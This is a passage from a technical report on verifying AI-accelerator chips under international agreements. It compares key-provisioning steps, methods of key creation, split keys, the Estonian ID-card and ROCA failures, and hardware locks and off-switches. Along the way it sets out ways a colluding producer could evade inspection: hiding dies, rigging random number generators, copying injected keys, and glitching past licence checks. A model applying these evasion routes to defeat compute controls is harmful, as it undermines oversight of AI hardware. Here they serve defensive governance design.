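Identifiers are still useful for finding missing chips. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a short fingerprint computed from its list of chip identifiers. The list would stay private, but any later change to an entry would change the fingerprint. Cankaya infers that TSMC has a complete list, which is plausible because a foundry has commercial reasons to trace its dies.

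The fingerprint would protect the list from later changes, but it couldn't show that the list was complete when TSMC made it. Cankaya considers a list that was false from the start a somewhat contrived worry. That may be fair for past production at TSMC, but leaving dies off the list is the obvious way to cheat for a state that controls its own foundry and expects inspectors.

### Comparing the three steps

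No published source appears to compare wafer probe, final test and system-level test as steps for supervised provisioning. Producers also keep their yields private, so the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a producer makes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 60,000 dies. Of these, 70 percent pass wafer probe, leaving 42,000. Packaging and final test leave 95 percent of those, or 39,900, and 99 percent of the remainder pass system-level test, so the producer ships 39,501 chips. Each column below assumes that a chip gets its key only after passing that column's step.

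| | Wafer probe | Final test | System-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long working dies are blank | Only during probe | Through dicing, transport and packaging | Through final test and system-level test as well |
| Keys issued | 42,000 | 39,900 | 39,501 |
| Keys on later rejects | 2,499 | 399 | 0 |
| Firm to inspect | Foundry or specialist test firm | Assembly and test firm | Assembly and test firm or board maker |
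| Link to the finished package | Identifies only the die | Can cover the package | Can cover the package |

If the producer had keyed every die before probing it, 20,499 dies that never shipped would have valid identities. Those identities are a greater concern than the wasted keys, which take almost no effort to generate. Some rejects are only partly faulty, and a buyer might still use an accelerator with a few broken cores. Moving rejects to SCRAP and cancelling their certificates would reduce the risk if someone checked that both were done.

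Installing the key at probe minimises the time that working dies exist without one, but it fits badly with OpenTitan. An OpenTitan die must enter a production state before it receives its identity, and this closes the scan functions that the package test site uses to look for faults. Only RMA can reopen them, after which the chip can no longer be used commercially. Caliptra is more flexible because, with authorisation, it can reopen some test functions in the larger chip after clearing its own working secrets. A designer who wanted to install keys at probe would have to plan for this before manufacture.

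At final test, the factory can finish its scan tests, close access and then install the key. System-level test can then check the new identity. Waiting until system-level test to install the key avoids nearly all the waste, but by then the blank chips are finished products and easy to sell. That test may also take place at a board maker, which gives inspectors another site to cover.

The number of sites could matter more than the technical differences between the steps. If one foundry probes every wafer and five contractors run final test, a small team of inspectors might cover the foundry but not the contractors. If the foundry also packages and tests the chips, the same team could cover the whole line.

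### Packages with several compute dies

NVIDIA's B200 joins two large compute dies in one package. NVIDIA refers to the product's private signing key in the singular, which suggests one key per package but doesn't rule out a second. AMD's MI350 has even more pieces of silicon.

One key per package is simpler for customers because each registry entry or licence then corresponds to one product, and one chip answers each challenge. However, if the compute dies all have the same design and only one in each package receives a key, half the working dies in a two-die product will normally stay blank. Inspectors then couldn't treat a blank die as a warning sign, and a producer could pair two blank dies in an unregistered accelerator.

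Installing one key in each compute die solves this problem because every working die should then have a key. It also lets inspectors challenge each die separately. However, it requires more keys and certificates, and each package that fails at final test wastes several of them. The registry also has to record which keys belong to the same accelerator, or someone might use a licence for one accelerator to run dies in two different ones.

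A package certificate could combine the two approaches. Suppose an accelerator contains compute dies A and B, and each received its own key earlier. At final test, the provisioning station would:

1. read the identifiers of A, B and any other dies in the package;
2. send A and B fresh challenges and check their answers;
3. sign a certificate listing every identifier, with the public keys of A and B.

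A verifier would later repeat the challenges and compare the responses with the list. If a different package responded using B's key, the verifier would see the mismatch, as long as the verifier knew which package each response came from.

If only A has a key, the certificate can still list B's identifier. A would read that identifier over wiring inside the package and include it in its signed attestation. This is weaker than giving B its own key, because another die could return B's number, and A's firmware could report the number without reading it. Memory stacks come from other suppliers and may offer only a serial number, so the certificate would record their presence without authenticating them.

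Caliptra's fuses may not have room for an identifier for every piece of silicon in an accelerator. CHIPS Alliance reserves 96 bytes of the fuses for certificate attributes in a fixed format. Six 16-byte identifiers would fill that space, and some accelerators contain more than ten pieces of silicon. The station could instead put the list of identifiers in a second signed document, stored outside those fuses, that specifies the key in Caliptra's certificate.

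### The choice in different situations

Final test is the natural choice for a designer auditing its own contractor, because the contractor already has the testers and the packaged chips, and the designer can install keys after the scan tests without changing much of the line. A large cloud company buying chips built for it could have the device secret written at final test and sign the certificates when the chips are delivered, as Trippel and colleagues describe.

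Wafer probe is a better choice if inspectors can reach the foundry but not the packaging plants, or if they mainly fear that good dies will disappear before packaging. The chip's design would then have to allow later testing without exposing the key, and someone would still need to link the die's key to a package certificate after assembly. System-level test makes sense as the main provisioning step if inspectors can watch finished chips from final test onwards, for instance because both tests happen in one building.

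For a rival state's production line, the strongest arrangement would probably be to give each die an identifier at wafer probe and install its key at final test. Inspectors would record each working die's identifier at probe. At final test, they would issue a certificate only for an identifier already on their list, and only once. A second chip with the same identifier would fail the check, and so would a die that had bypassed the probe floor.

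Inspectors could make identifiers harder to transfer between chips by adapting a feature of OpenTitan's test plan. At wafer probe, the tester writes a 32-byte secret into a part of the chip's memory that can't be read while the chip is in test mode. At final test, the chip creates its device key and sends back its public key, along with a hash of the public key and the secret. The provisioning server also has the secret, so it can check the hash. A correct hash indicates that the public key came from something that had the secret written at probe.

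In OpenTitan's plan, the producer's equipment supplies that value. Under supervision, the inspectors would choose a different value for each die. They would also need their own connection to the die, because a rigged tester that relayed the value could keep a copy and compute a valid hash for a key held on a laptop. Even an encrypted connection would protect the value only if the die kept it secret, which depends on whether the producer built the die as designed.

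With this two-step method, a die that disappeared between the test and packaging floors would leave an identifier without a certificate. Inspectors could work out which dies were missing by comparing those identifiers with those of rejected dies, but this would not stop a missing die from running.

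## Creating a key that is unique and known only to the chip

The factory can use any of three established methods to give a chip a secret key, whichever step it does this at. An HSM can generate the key and send it to the chip, the chip can generate the key with its own random number generator, or the chip can derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon. The finished chip answers challenges in the same way with all three methods. For an inspector, they differ mainly in who could learn the key and how much of the process can be observed.

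### Injection from an HSM

In the first method, injection, the secret comes from outside the chip. OpenTitan documents the protocol message by message:

1. The tester reads the chip's device identifier and passes it to the local server with the HSM, which returns the chip's unlock codes.
2. The tester unlocks the chip and loads the provisioning software. The chip checks the software's signature against a public key in its read-only memory.
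3. The chip generates a temporary key pair. It sends out the temporary public key and its identifier with an authentication tag, and the server checks the tag.
4. The server generates the device secret and the certificate. It encrypts both so that only the holder of the temporary private key can open them, and the tester passes the package on.
5. The chip opens the package, checks the sender against a list in the provisioning software, and writes the secret into its permanent memory.
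6. The tester installs the factory firmware. The chip derives its device key and compares the public half with the certificate.

If everyone follows the protocol, the chip and the server with its HSM both know the secret at some point. The tester carries it only in encrypted form.

The protocol doesn't require the server to prove that it has deleted its copy. Even if it did, proving that one copy was deleted wouldn't show that there was never another. NVIDIA's promise to destroy all copies of the H100's identity key is hard to verify for the same reason. A colluding producer would probably prefer injection, since every secret passes through one machine and can be copied without changing the chip.

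Injection also depends on the chip's own random number generator. If the temporary private key in step 3 is predictable, a test firm that recorded the encrypted package can decrypt it later.

The method does have advantages. Engineers can test one HSM's random number generator far more thoroughly than the generators in thousands of chips, and the HSM can compare each new secret with earlier ones to avoid duplicates. Inspectors could also supply or examine the HSM, which they would want to do anyway to protect the endorsement key.

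### Generation inside the chip

OpenTitan's second protocol starts with the same two steps. The chip then generates all its secrets from its own source of randomness, writes them into its permanent memory and sets the fuse locks. After the exchange of public key and tag described earlier, the server returns a certificate with its own tag. The chip checks this tag before storing the certificate. The firmware installation and final comparison are the same as before.

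The secret never leaves the chip, so if the chip works as described, nobody else learns it. Inspectors could record every message between the tester and the chip and confirm that none contained the secret in plain form, but they couldn't see how the chip generated it. A rigged generator could compute each secret from the device identifier and a master number, as explained earlier, and the recorded messages would look normal.

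The provisioning software is another weak point because it runs while the chip creates the secret. A rigged version could set the secret to a preset value or hide it in an ordinary-looking status message. The signature check stops the test firm from loading its own version, but whoever holds the software signing key can approve a bad one. Inspectors could ask for the source code, build the software themselves and compare the result with what the tester loads into each chip. This is one of their more useful checks because software is much easier to review than a finished circuit.

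A random number generator produces a different output each time, so the chip has to store the secret permanently. Bellemare objects to using fuses for this because an attacker may be able to read them with a microscope. For a producer that wants copies of many keys, rigging the generator would be much less work than imaging chips one by one.

### Derivation from a physical unclonable function

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on differences the factory can't control. Two transistors with the same design react slightly differently to the same voltage because their dimensions and the impurities added to the silicon vary a little. Bellemare writes the function as Π(x) = y, where x is a challenge, such as an instruction to read certain cells, and y is the response. A good PUF is easy to read, differs from chip to chip, gives nearly the same response each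 time and is hard to copy or simulate. Ideally, tampering with the PUF also changes its response.

The cell readings vary slightly between starts because heat, voltage and ageing affect the circuit. A key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs error correction. At enrolment, the first reading in the factory, the chip derives a key from its cells and stores a little extra information, called helper data. The station certifies the public key as before. At each later start, the chip reads the cells again, uses the helper data to correct errors and derives the same key. The key disappears when the power goes off.

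To see how the correction works, suppose three cells read 1, 0, 1 at enrolment. The helper data record a 1 for each pair of neighbouring cells that differ and a 0 for each pair that match, which gives 1, 1. Later, when the chip is running hot, the cells read 1, 0, 0. The first two still differ but the last two now match, which gives 1, 0. If only one cell has changed, it must be the third, because a change in the first would have altered only the first comparison and a change in the second would have altered both. The chip changes the third value back to 1 and recovers 1, 0, 1.

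The helper data show that the cells are either 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0. Three cells therefore provide only one secret bit, and only if both patterns are equally likely. At that rate, a 256-bit secret needs 768 cells. Real designs use better codes, and space isn't a problem on a large chip. In the design by Raj and colleagues, each bit takes up as much space as six simple logic gates.

This design also shows why inspectors should ask what a PUF is used for. It stores the expected responses at enrolment, with parity bits that correct errors in 16-bit segments, and the wider system keeps chip identifiers and cryptographic keys in an off-chip database. That suits a company tracking counterfeits, but a response stored in a database can't be the source of a private key that exists only inside the chip. To produce such a key, the response must stay inside the chip from the first reading onwards, and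 the factory must permanently disable any test function that exposes it.

PUFs that generate keys are already in wide commercial use, especially in small connected devices. Bellemare considers them a good candidate for creating a key that nobody knows, but cautions that their security limits need more study. One type applies a high voltage to pairs of identical transistors until one of each pair breaks down. The result is very stable, but researchers showed that an attacker with an electron microscope could see which transistor had broken and recover the key with high accuracy.

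A manufacturer can't choose the random variations in a real PUF, but it can replace the PUF with a circuit that returns preset values with a bit of artificial noise. The usual claim that PUFs resist even their manufacturer therefore holds only if the chip contains a real PUF. Bellemare acknowledges that a PUF doesn't prove that the rest of the chip matches its design, unless the key somehow depends on the whole circuit.

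| Method | Who knows the secret if everyone follows the design | How a colluding producer could learn it | What inspectors could check during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | The chip, and the server with its HSM | Copy it at the server | The HSM and its software |
| Generation in the chip | The chip | Rig the generator or the provisioning software | The software loaded and all messages at the chip's pins |
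| PUF | The chip, while it has power | Read the cells at enrolment, or replace the PUF with preset values | The same, plus closure of the PUF's test functions |

Generating the key inside the chip is the simplest good choice for a designer auditing its contractor, because the designer trusts its own circuit and the contractor never handles the key. An inspector facing a rival state can't trust the circuit, so recording the messages isn't enough.

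### Letting the inspector contribute randomness

Inspectors could avoid relying entirely on the chip's random number generator by adding a random number of their own. The worked example below adapts published cryptography. Neither OpenTitan nor CHIPS Alliance includes such a step in its provisioning instructions. In the elliptic-curve notation introduced earlier, x·G is the public key for private key x.

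1. The chip picks a private number x0 and sends out P0 = x0·G. This commits the chip to x0, because no other private number gives the same P0.
2. The inspector picks a random number r and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip adds the two to get its final private key, x = x0 + r, and sends out the public key P.
4. The inspector calculates P0 + r·G independently, checks that it equals P, and challenges the chip to prove that it holds the matching private key.

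Because (x0 + r)·G equals x0·G + r·G, the inspector can verify, without learning x0 or x, that the chip used r.

The earlier toy system works the same way, except that public keys are multiplied instead of added. Suppose the chip picks 7, so it sends 13, and the inspector picks 8. The final private key is 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 4 after division by 11, so its public key is 2⁴ = 16. To check this, the inspector computes 2⁸, which leaves 3 after division by 23, and multiplies 13 by 3 to get 39, which leaves 16 after division by 23, matching the public key.

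Suppose the producer wants the chip to end up with private key 5, which is already stored on a laptop. That requires x0 and r to add up to 5, but the chip has to commit to x0 before anyone on the producer's side sees r. A guess succeeds one time in 11 here and practically never at real key sizes, so the producer can't preset the final key. Adding r also protects against a generator that keeps producing the same number. If two chips both pick 7 and the inspector gives them 8 and 1, their private keys are 4 and 8, and their public keys are different.

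The order of the messages is essential. If the inspector had sent 8 first, the producer could have told the chip to pick 8. Since 8 + 8 = 16 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, the chip would have kept the preset key and still passed the inspector's check.

However, the procedure doesn't keep the key secret from the producer. If the producer knows that x0 is 7, perhaps because it rigged the generator, and its tester reads r = 8 on the way to the chip, it can add them just as the chip does. The inspector's calculation comes out the same. The producer could later write the key into a second chip elsewhere. Joint randomness therefore gives good evidence that a key was new and unique when the chip created it, but no evidence that only the chip knows it.

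Sending r over a connection the producer can't read would help if the producer had preset x0 but otherwise built the chip honestly, because the producer wouldn't know r, the other half of the sum. But a chip built dishonestly has the whole private key and can leak it after the inspectors leave.

The inspector's half also creates a risk for the producer. Suppose the chip's random number generator is so poor that x0 takes one of only a million values. An outsider who knows neither x0 nor r still can't guess x, because r is properly random, but an inspector who kept r could try all million values of x0 against the public key and recover x. Producers would reasonably demand that the inspector destroy r after the check, although later auditors then couldn't repeat the check and would have to rely on a signed record.

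*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes a working version of joint generation for security tokens, the small USB devices people use to log in to websites. The design allows for the possibility that a manufacturer or someone in the supply chain has put a backdoor in the token. The user's web browser acts as the inspector. It first sends the token a hash of a random number, which commits the browser to that number without revealing it. The token then sends its half of the public key, and the browser reveals the number. The token checks the number against the hash before adding the two halves.

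The extra commitment stops the browser from choosing its number after seeing the token's half. In a factory, it would prevent an inspector from trying many values of r until the public key had some hidden feature, such as a pattern that marks the chip. A producer that distrusts the inspectors would want this protection.

The token performs only one computationally intensive operation to create the key, compared with at least three in an earlier protocol. True2F ran on a token that Google employees already used, with modified firmware. A login took the token 57 milliseconds, compared with 23 for the ordinary method, and registering with a website took 109 milliseconds instead of 64. These times exclude joint key generation because the token already had its master key. But that step should add little to the time an AI chip spends on the tester, since it needs only one intensive operation.

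True2F keeps keys more secret than the factory example does because the browser stays between the token and the outside world. A signature contains a random component, where a malicious token could hide pieces of its private key. In True2F, the browser prevents this by helping to create each signature. Dauterman and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to compromise both the token and the user's computer to get the keys. They don't claim to stop leaks through timing, a concealed radio or physical access to a stolen token.

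An AI chip in the producer's own data center has no such trusted go-between. The producer can read whatever the chip sends out, so a chip with a backdoor can leak the key to the producer. The True2F result supports using joint generation to get properly random keys, but its secrecy guarantee doesn't apply here.

### Adding randomness after the factory

Caliptra has a feature that looks similar. CHIPS Alliance reserves four separately lockable 8-byte groups of fuses, 256 bits in total, for "field entropy", which is random data written into the chip after it leaves manufacturing. Having several groups would allow someone to add entropy at different times.

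If a later owner adds random data to the chip (field entropy), a key that depends on both that data and the device secret would be safe from a factory that copied the secret. But field entropy can't protect the identity key that the factory certifies. Caliptra creates the request for that certificate during manufacturing, and the certificate would no longer match if the key later changed. Field entropy can only protect an additional key, which needs its own certificate. The issuer must first establish that the request for this certificate comes from the right chip. If the issuer relies on the identity key alone, a thief with a copy of that key can request a certificate for a key made on a laptop.

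Field entropy is useful when the chip's buyer distrusts the factory. But when a state makes chips for its own data centers, the owner who adds the randomness may work for the same government as the factory that copied the secret. Inspectors could add the randomness themselves, but checking that the chip used it would be harder than in the worked example, because chips commonly mix secrets with a one-way function, which leaves outsiders no simple equation like P = P0 + r·G to check.

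A chip designed for joint generation could store r in its fuses and add it to x0 at every startup. This would be a modest change, but the designer would have to make it before manufacture.

### Splitting the key between suppliers

A stronger approach is to ensure that no single chip ever holds the whole private key. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) presents a prototype hardware security module, Myst, that works this way. It has 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, with the chips in each group coming from different manufacturers. Myst was meant to keep keys safe even if some of the chips contained undetectable backdoors.

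To create a key, each chip in a group picks a private share and calculates its public share. The chips exchange hashes of their public shares, then reveal the shares and check them against the hashes. Without the hashes, one chip could wait to see the others' public shares and choose its own so that the total became a key it knew. The group's public key combines all the public shares. With the toy numbers, private shares 7, 5 and 3 have public shares 13, 9 and 8, which are multiplied and divided by 23 to leave a remainder of 16, the public key. The matching private key is 7 + 5 + 3 = 15, or 4 modulo 11, which no chip ever calculates.

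The chips can sign without combining their shares of the private key because a Schnorr signature is a sum. Each chip multiplies the same number by its share and adds a random number. A computer adds the results from all the chips to get the signature that the complete private key would have produced, so a forger would need to control every chip in the group.

Mavroudis and colleagues measured the cost on real hardware:

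| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Creating a key | A group of three took 303 milliseconds longer than a single chip; each further chip added about 90 |
| Signing | About 517 milliseconds, whatever the size of the group |
| Decryption | About 119 milliseconds, with less than 1 percent added by using a group |
| Throughput with all 40 groups | 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second |

The signing time excludes an average of 169 milliseconds of preparation per signature, which the system can do in advance. Key creation takes longer in larger groups because every chip has to exchange messages with the others, but a factory creates each key only once.

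The estimated chance that at least one supplier is honest is 1 − pᵏ, where p is the chance that any one supplier is compromised and k is the number of suppliers. With three suppliers and p at 10 percent, this is 99.9 percent. The estimate assumes that suppliers fail independently, which is reasonable for rival companies in different countries. If one state controls all the suppliers, using more of them hardly helps. Myst also relies on a trusted operator to choose the chips and on correct software in all of them.

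Mavroudis and colleagues didn't design Myst for AI accelerators, but an adapted version could keep one share in the producer's compute die and another in a small security chip supplied by the inspecting side. This fixes the main weakness of joint generation, because the inspector no longer hands r to the producer's chip. Since r stays in the second chip, x never exists in one place, and the producer could know x0 and still be unable to sign.

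Several things would have to change. Someone could remove the small chip and attach it to different hardware, so it would need to be inside the package, with some way to detect removal. The inspecting side would also have to persuade the producer that the chip wasn't a spying device. That may be the harder problem, and one approach would be for the two sides to examine random samples together.

Taking half a second to sign is acceptable for a weekly licence renewal but too slow for a location check that times a signed reply, since light could travel to a point 75,000 kilometres away and back in that time. An accelerator would need a security chip much faster than Myst's smart cards, or a location protocol that doesn't include the signing time.

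In Myst's most secure setting, every chip in the group must take part, so the key can't be used if even one chip fails or does not take part. Mavroudis and colleagues note that a looser rule, such as requiring any two of three chips, keeps the group working if one stops. But if the producer supplied two of the three, it could sign without the inspector. An agreement would have to require the inspector's share every time and provide a way to replace accelerators whose security chips had failed.

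Even then, a split key protects only the signature. The inspector's chip can refuse to sign without a fresh challenge, but it can't verify the compute die's firmware report unless it can measure the firmware independently.

### Estonia's keys from outside the card

Estonian identity cards contain a chip with private keys that people use to log in to public services, sign documents and vote online. The manufacturer's contract required each card to generate these private keys itself and never release them. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) examined the cards' public certificates and found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip. In several cases, different people's cards contained the same private key, so those people could impersonate one another. A separate fault put corrupted public keys into some certificates, which in one case made it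 possible to recover the full private key.

ID.ee's official 2018 notice, *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, reports that over 74,000 cards were affected, about 12,500 of them still valid. People had renewed these cards at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Officials knew of no misuse. The manufacturer, Gemalto, denied breaking the security requirements. According to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*, the police later sued for €152 million, and Gemalto regretted that the police had broken off settlement talks.

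Postimees' newspaper report *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* quotes Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, the company that helped verify the fault, who thought Gemalto had probably done this to save time. Generating a key on one of those cards could take minutes, and people were waiting in line. Ansper also thought it was impossible to say whether anyone had stolen a key.

This case is unusually close to a test of whether an inspector can detect a problem just by being present. The machines were in the police's own offices, yet a police audit found that the agency had no idea they were generating keys outside the cards. An inspector standing beside the machine would have seen a card go in and come out with a valid certificate. To detect the problem, the inspector would have had to record the commands at the card's contacts, where a command to load a key differs from one to generate a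 key. If the machine encrypted its commands, the inspector would also have had to know what the machine's software did.

Timing might have been another clue, since the keys appeared faster than the cards could usually make them. Inspectors of AI chips probably couldn't use this clue. The Estonian cards used RSA, which requires a slow search for large prime numbers, whereas an elliptic-curve private key is little more than a random number and can be made quickly.

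Two cards with the same private key also have the same public key, so a simple comparison of the public certificates could have revealed the duplicates years earlier. The many keys that had been generated outside a card but never duplicated were harder to spot, and Cybernetica had to run statistical tests on the public keys to find them. According to Postimees, verification took nearly 18 months after Parsovs reported his suspicion, partly because the authorities didn't take him at his word.

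### The Infineon flaw

In 2017, researchers disclosed a different fault, ROCA, that affected Estonian cards whose chips had generated their own keys. Petr Svenda, one of the researchers, who also worked on Myst, explains in The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card (Q&A)* that the chip hardware was sound and the fault was in a software library included with Infineon's chips. Many of the security modules that protect PCs contained the same library. Dauterman and colleagues cite ROCA as a case where special security hardware left users worse off than ordinary software would have.

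An RSA private key depends on two secret primes, and the public key includes their product. Finding primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library used a shortcut. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the primes followed a pattern based on a number M, the product of many small primes.

A small version uses M = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Any prime larger than 5 leaves one of eight remainders when divided by 30. Suppose a generator saves time by producing only primes that leave 1, 7, 13 or 19. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those four remainders. For example, 37 × 43 = 1,591 leaves 1. A product of ordinary primes leaves one of the four only about half the time, so ten public keys that all did would be strong evidence of the shortcut. For 1,024-bit primes, the real library's M was the product of the first 126 primes, a 961-bit number. The pattern was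 therefore easy to recognise, and it left so few possible primes that, for some key lengths, an attacker could work out the private key from the public key.

An inspector at the factory would have seen nothing wrong, because the card generated its own key, no secret left it, the certificate matched, and the keys were all different. Even a complete recording of the messages would have shown a correct run. Only a review of the library, or tests of the public keys by someone who thought to look for the pattern, could have revealed the problem. With elliptic-curve keys, joint generation would have protected against a comparable weakness in the chip's random numbers, as long as outsiders didn't learn r.

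The consequences were large even without any known misuse. Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, according to *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), a notice from the country's Information System Authority (RIA). By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 percent of those in electronic use, and the state revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others.

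Estonia could recover so quickly because its cards accepted new keys. An AI chip whose only device secret is in locked fuses can't replace it, so if someone discovered a flaw in its key generation after delivery, the chip would keep a weak key permanently. A designer can prepare for this by leaving room for a second key, but inspectors would then have to supervise its creation too, possibly in a data center long after the chip left the factory.

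## Making a chip without a valid key unable to run

Even the best method of creating keys can't control a working die that never receives one. If dies can run without a key, inspectors have to account for every die from wafer probe to shipment, because any that goes missing could become an ungoverned accelerator. Requiring a valid key for computation makes a diverted die unusable until someone activates it, so inspectors can spend most of their effort on activation and less on tracking every tray.

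Counting dies would still be worthwhile, because a producer could store locked chips in the hope that the lock fails later. For example, a key that leaked in the third year of an agreement could unlock all the chips the producer hid in the first two.

A separate activation key or a signed licence, rather than the device key, usually activates a chip. To make chips without a device key unusable, a designer has to make activation depend on that key. For example, inspectors could release a chip's activation key only after the chip has answered a challenge with a certified device key.

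### Firmware and lifecycle locks

Firmware that will not start without permission is the quickest lock to introduce, but also the weakest. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), James Petrie describes one for export controls. After the usual signature check on its firmware, the chip checks its memory for an unused licence signed by a regulator. The licence allows a set amount of computation, which the chip counts down. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests metering several things at once, such as running time, energy and memory traffic, so that tampering with one measurement is not enough to evade the limit.

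An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to bypass the licence check. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the most common physical attack is to replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage during the signature check, which can make an unprotected chip accept the replacement. Usage metering is also vulnerable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates metering based on existing performance counters as the weakest type against an adversary, because engineers designed those counters for debugging and firmware can access them. A hostile designer can bypass the licence check without an attack by signing firmware that leaves it out.

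Firmware has the advantage of being faster to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in hardware controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

A stronger option is a lifecycle lock. A designer could keep an accelerator's compute cores off, much as OpenTitan and Caliptra keep a new die inactive, until the chip has verified an inspector's signature on its device identifier. This moves the decision from replaceable firmware into the circuit, and the chip needs to store only the inspector's public key. But an attacker still needs to defeat only one circuit.

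### Locking the logic itself

Logic locking makes a circuit compute correctly only with a secret key. The designer adds gates to the circuit and connects each one to a key bit. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) gives the example of a selector, a small circuit that outputs one of two inputs, with one gate of each kind. The correct key is 0 for the XOR gate and 1 for the XNOR gate. If both bits are 1, the XOR gate inverts its signal and the selector can output the wrong bit. In a large circuit with a long key, a wrong key produces errors throughout the computation, and an attacker has no single yes-or-no check to skip.

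Bellemare lists the technique as a defence against a malicious foundry, and notes that the company HENSOLDT Cyber both researches it and makes chips.

Researchers later broke many early locking schemes, which inserted gates more or less at random. More recent designs are built to resist known attacks, and *K-Gate Lock* (2025) reports that its scheme resists the leading attacks with minimal overhead. *LockForge* (2025) reports that most schemes have no reference implementation, so outsiders can't easily check such claims.

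Logic locking can also create a new way for a circuit to leak secrets. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) tested three locking schemes on five encryption circuits. In one example, the circuit worked normally with the locking key 0, 0, but the key 1, 1 opened a path that carried a bit of the encryption key to the output. A designer who adds logic locking near the circuit that holds an AI chip's device key would have to rule out the same fault.

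### Remote activation since 2007

Chip designers wanted locks to stop foundries from selling surplus chips. Koushanfar's *Hardware Metering* uses that term for methods of tracking chips after fabrication. Early methods gave each chip an identifier. In 2007, Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* proposed locking each chip until the designer released it.

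The designer puts the lock in the chip's control circuit, which moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the circuit needs five states. Five storage bits can represent 32, so the designer adds 27 that do no useful work. Manufacturing variation, which PUFs also use, determines which added state each chip starts in. The foundry reads this state and sends it to the designer. Only the designer has the map of connections between states, so only the designer can calculate the inputs that take the chip to its working states. Some added states are "black holes" with no way out, so guessing the inputs can leave the chip permanently stuck.

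Alkabani and Koushanfar evaluated the scheme in software because they had received a $500,000 quote for making a test chip. With 12 storage bits and no black holes, random guessing unlocked the circuit after about 80,000 attempts on average. With two black holes, it never succeeded within a million attempts.

In 2008, Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), which uses XOR and XNOR gates to lock a chip's circuit. According to *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* (Plaza and Markov, 2014), one common key unlocks the circuit in every chip. The design's owner sends the key in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts it internally. A locked EPIC chip fails its tests, so the factory has to activate it before testing.

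This creates a loophole that hardware metering also has. Suppose a foundry makes 1,100 good chips and has them all unlocked for testing. It can deliver 1,000, report the other 100 as faulty and sell them. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) point out in *CSST* that the earlier schemes don't prevent such false reports.

*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) closed the loophole by letting the design's owner judge the tests. Each die generates a random number, which the foundry sends to the owner. The owner returns a test key, and the die then produces scrambled results that only the owner can interpret. The assembly firm repeats the exchange after packaging, and the owner sends an unlocking key only for chips that pass.

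| Scheme | Who holds the unlocking key | What the test firm sees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware metering | The designer, who calculates one for each chip | The wake-up state, then a working chip | 0.6 to 0.8 percent more area on the largest test circuit; no extra delay except on the smallest |
| EPIC | The design's owner, who has one common key | The encrypted key, then a working chip | A decryption circuit in every chip; a 2008 press summary claimed no effect on performance or power |
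| Secure Split-Test | The design's owner, who calculates one for each chip | Scrambled results, then keys for the chips that pass | 0.022 to 0.032 percent of the area of a ten-million-gate design; a wait for a test key for every die at both sites |

Waiting for a key while each die sits on the tester would be expensive, so the 2014 version by Rahman and colleagues lets each site test a whole batch and send all the results at once. The owner also sends the assembly firm a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the firm can't submit the foundry's old results instead of running its own tests. The circuitry for this version takes up about 0.02 to 1.6 percent of the chip's area, depending on how thoroughly the chip scrambles its results.

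All three schemes give control to the design's owner and treat the factory as the adversary. An inspector in a rival state would need the owner's role without owning the design. Secure Split-Test is poorly suited to this because the inspector must know the correct test results to judge the scrambled ones, and the producer may not want to reveal them.

Plaza and Markov's alternative looks more suitable. They lock the circuit so that it produces the correct outputs for the factory's test patterns with any key, but malfunctions in real use with a wrong one. A producer could test locked dies privately and request activation only for the good ones. Inspectors would count every activation as a finished chip, so the producer would gain nothing by misreporting yield.

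System-level test would still need a working chip, because it runs real software. *COMA* (Azar, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019) describes a lock that could allow temporary activation. The message that unlocks the chip changes every time, so one used for testing doesn't work later. Either a trusted companion chip in the same package or a remote server holds the underlying key. In the companion version, everything entering or leaving the locked chip passes through the companion. If the inspecting side supplied the companion, the producer would have to let a rival's chip handle all of its accelerator's data.

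### Off-switches throughout the chip

The strongest published proposal for AI accelerators repeats a small licence check thousands of times. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls each copy a security block. Each one controls a simple but essential piece of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. The blocks work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is 0 and the logic it controls is off. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
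2. The chip collects the nonces and sends them to an authoriser, probably through its owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce it approves.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches 0, the logic stops again.

The public key is part of the circuit, so every die made from the same masks has the off-switch before anyone provisions it. A die that goes missing right after wafer probe is locked as firmly as a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne note that if the control were on a separate chip, someone could divert accelerators before the factory added that chip.

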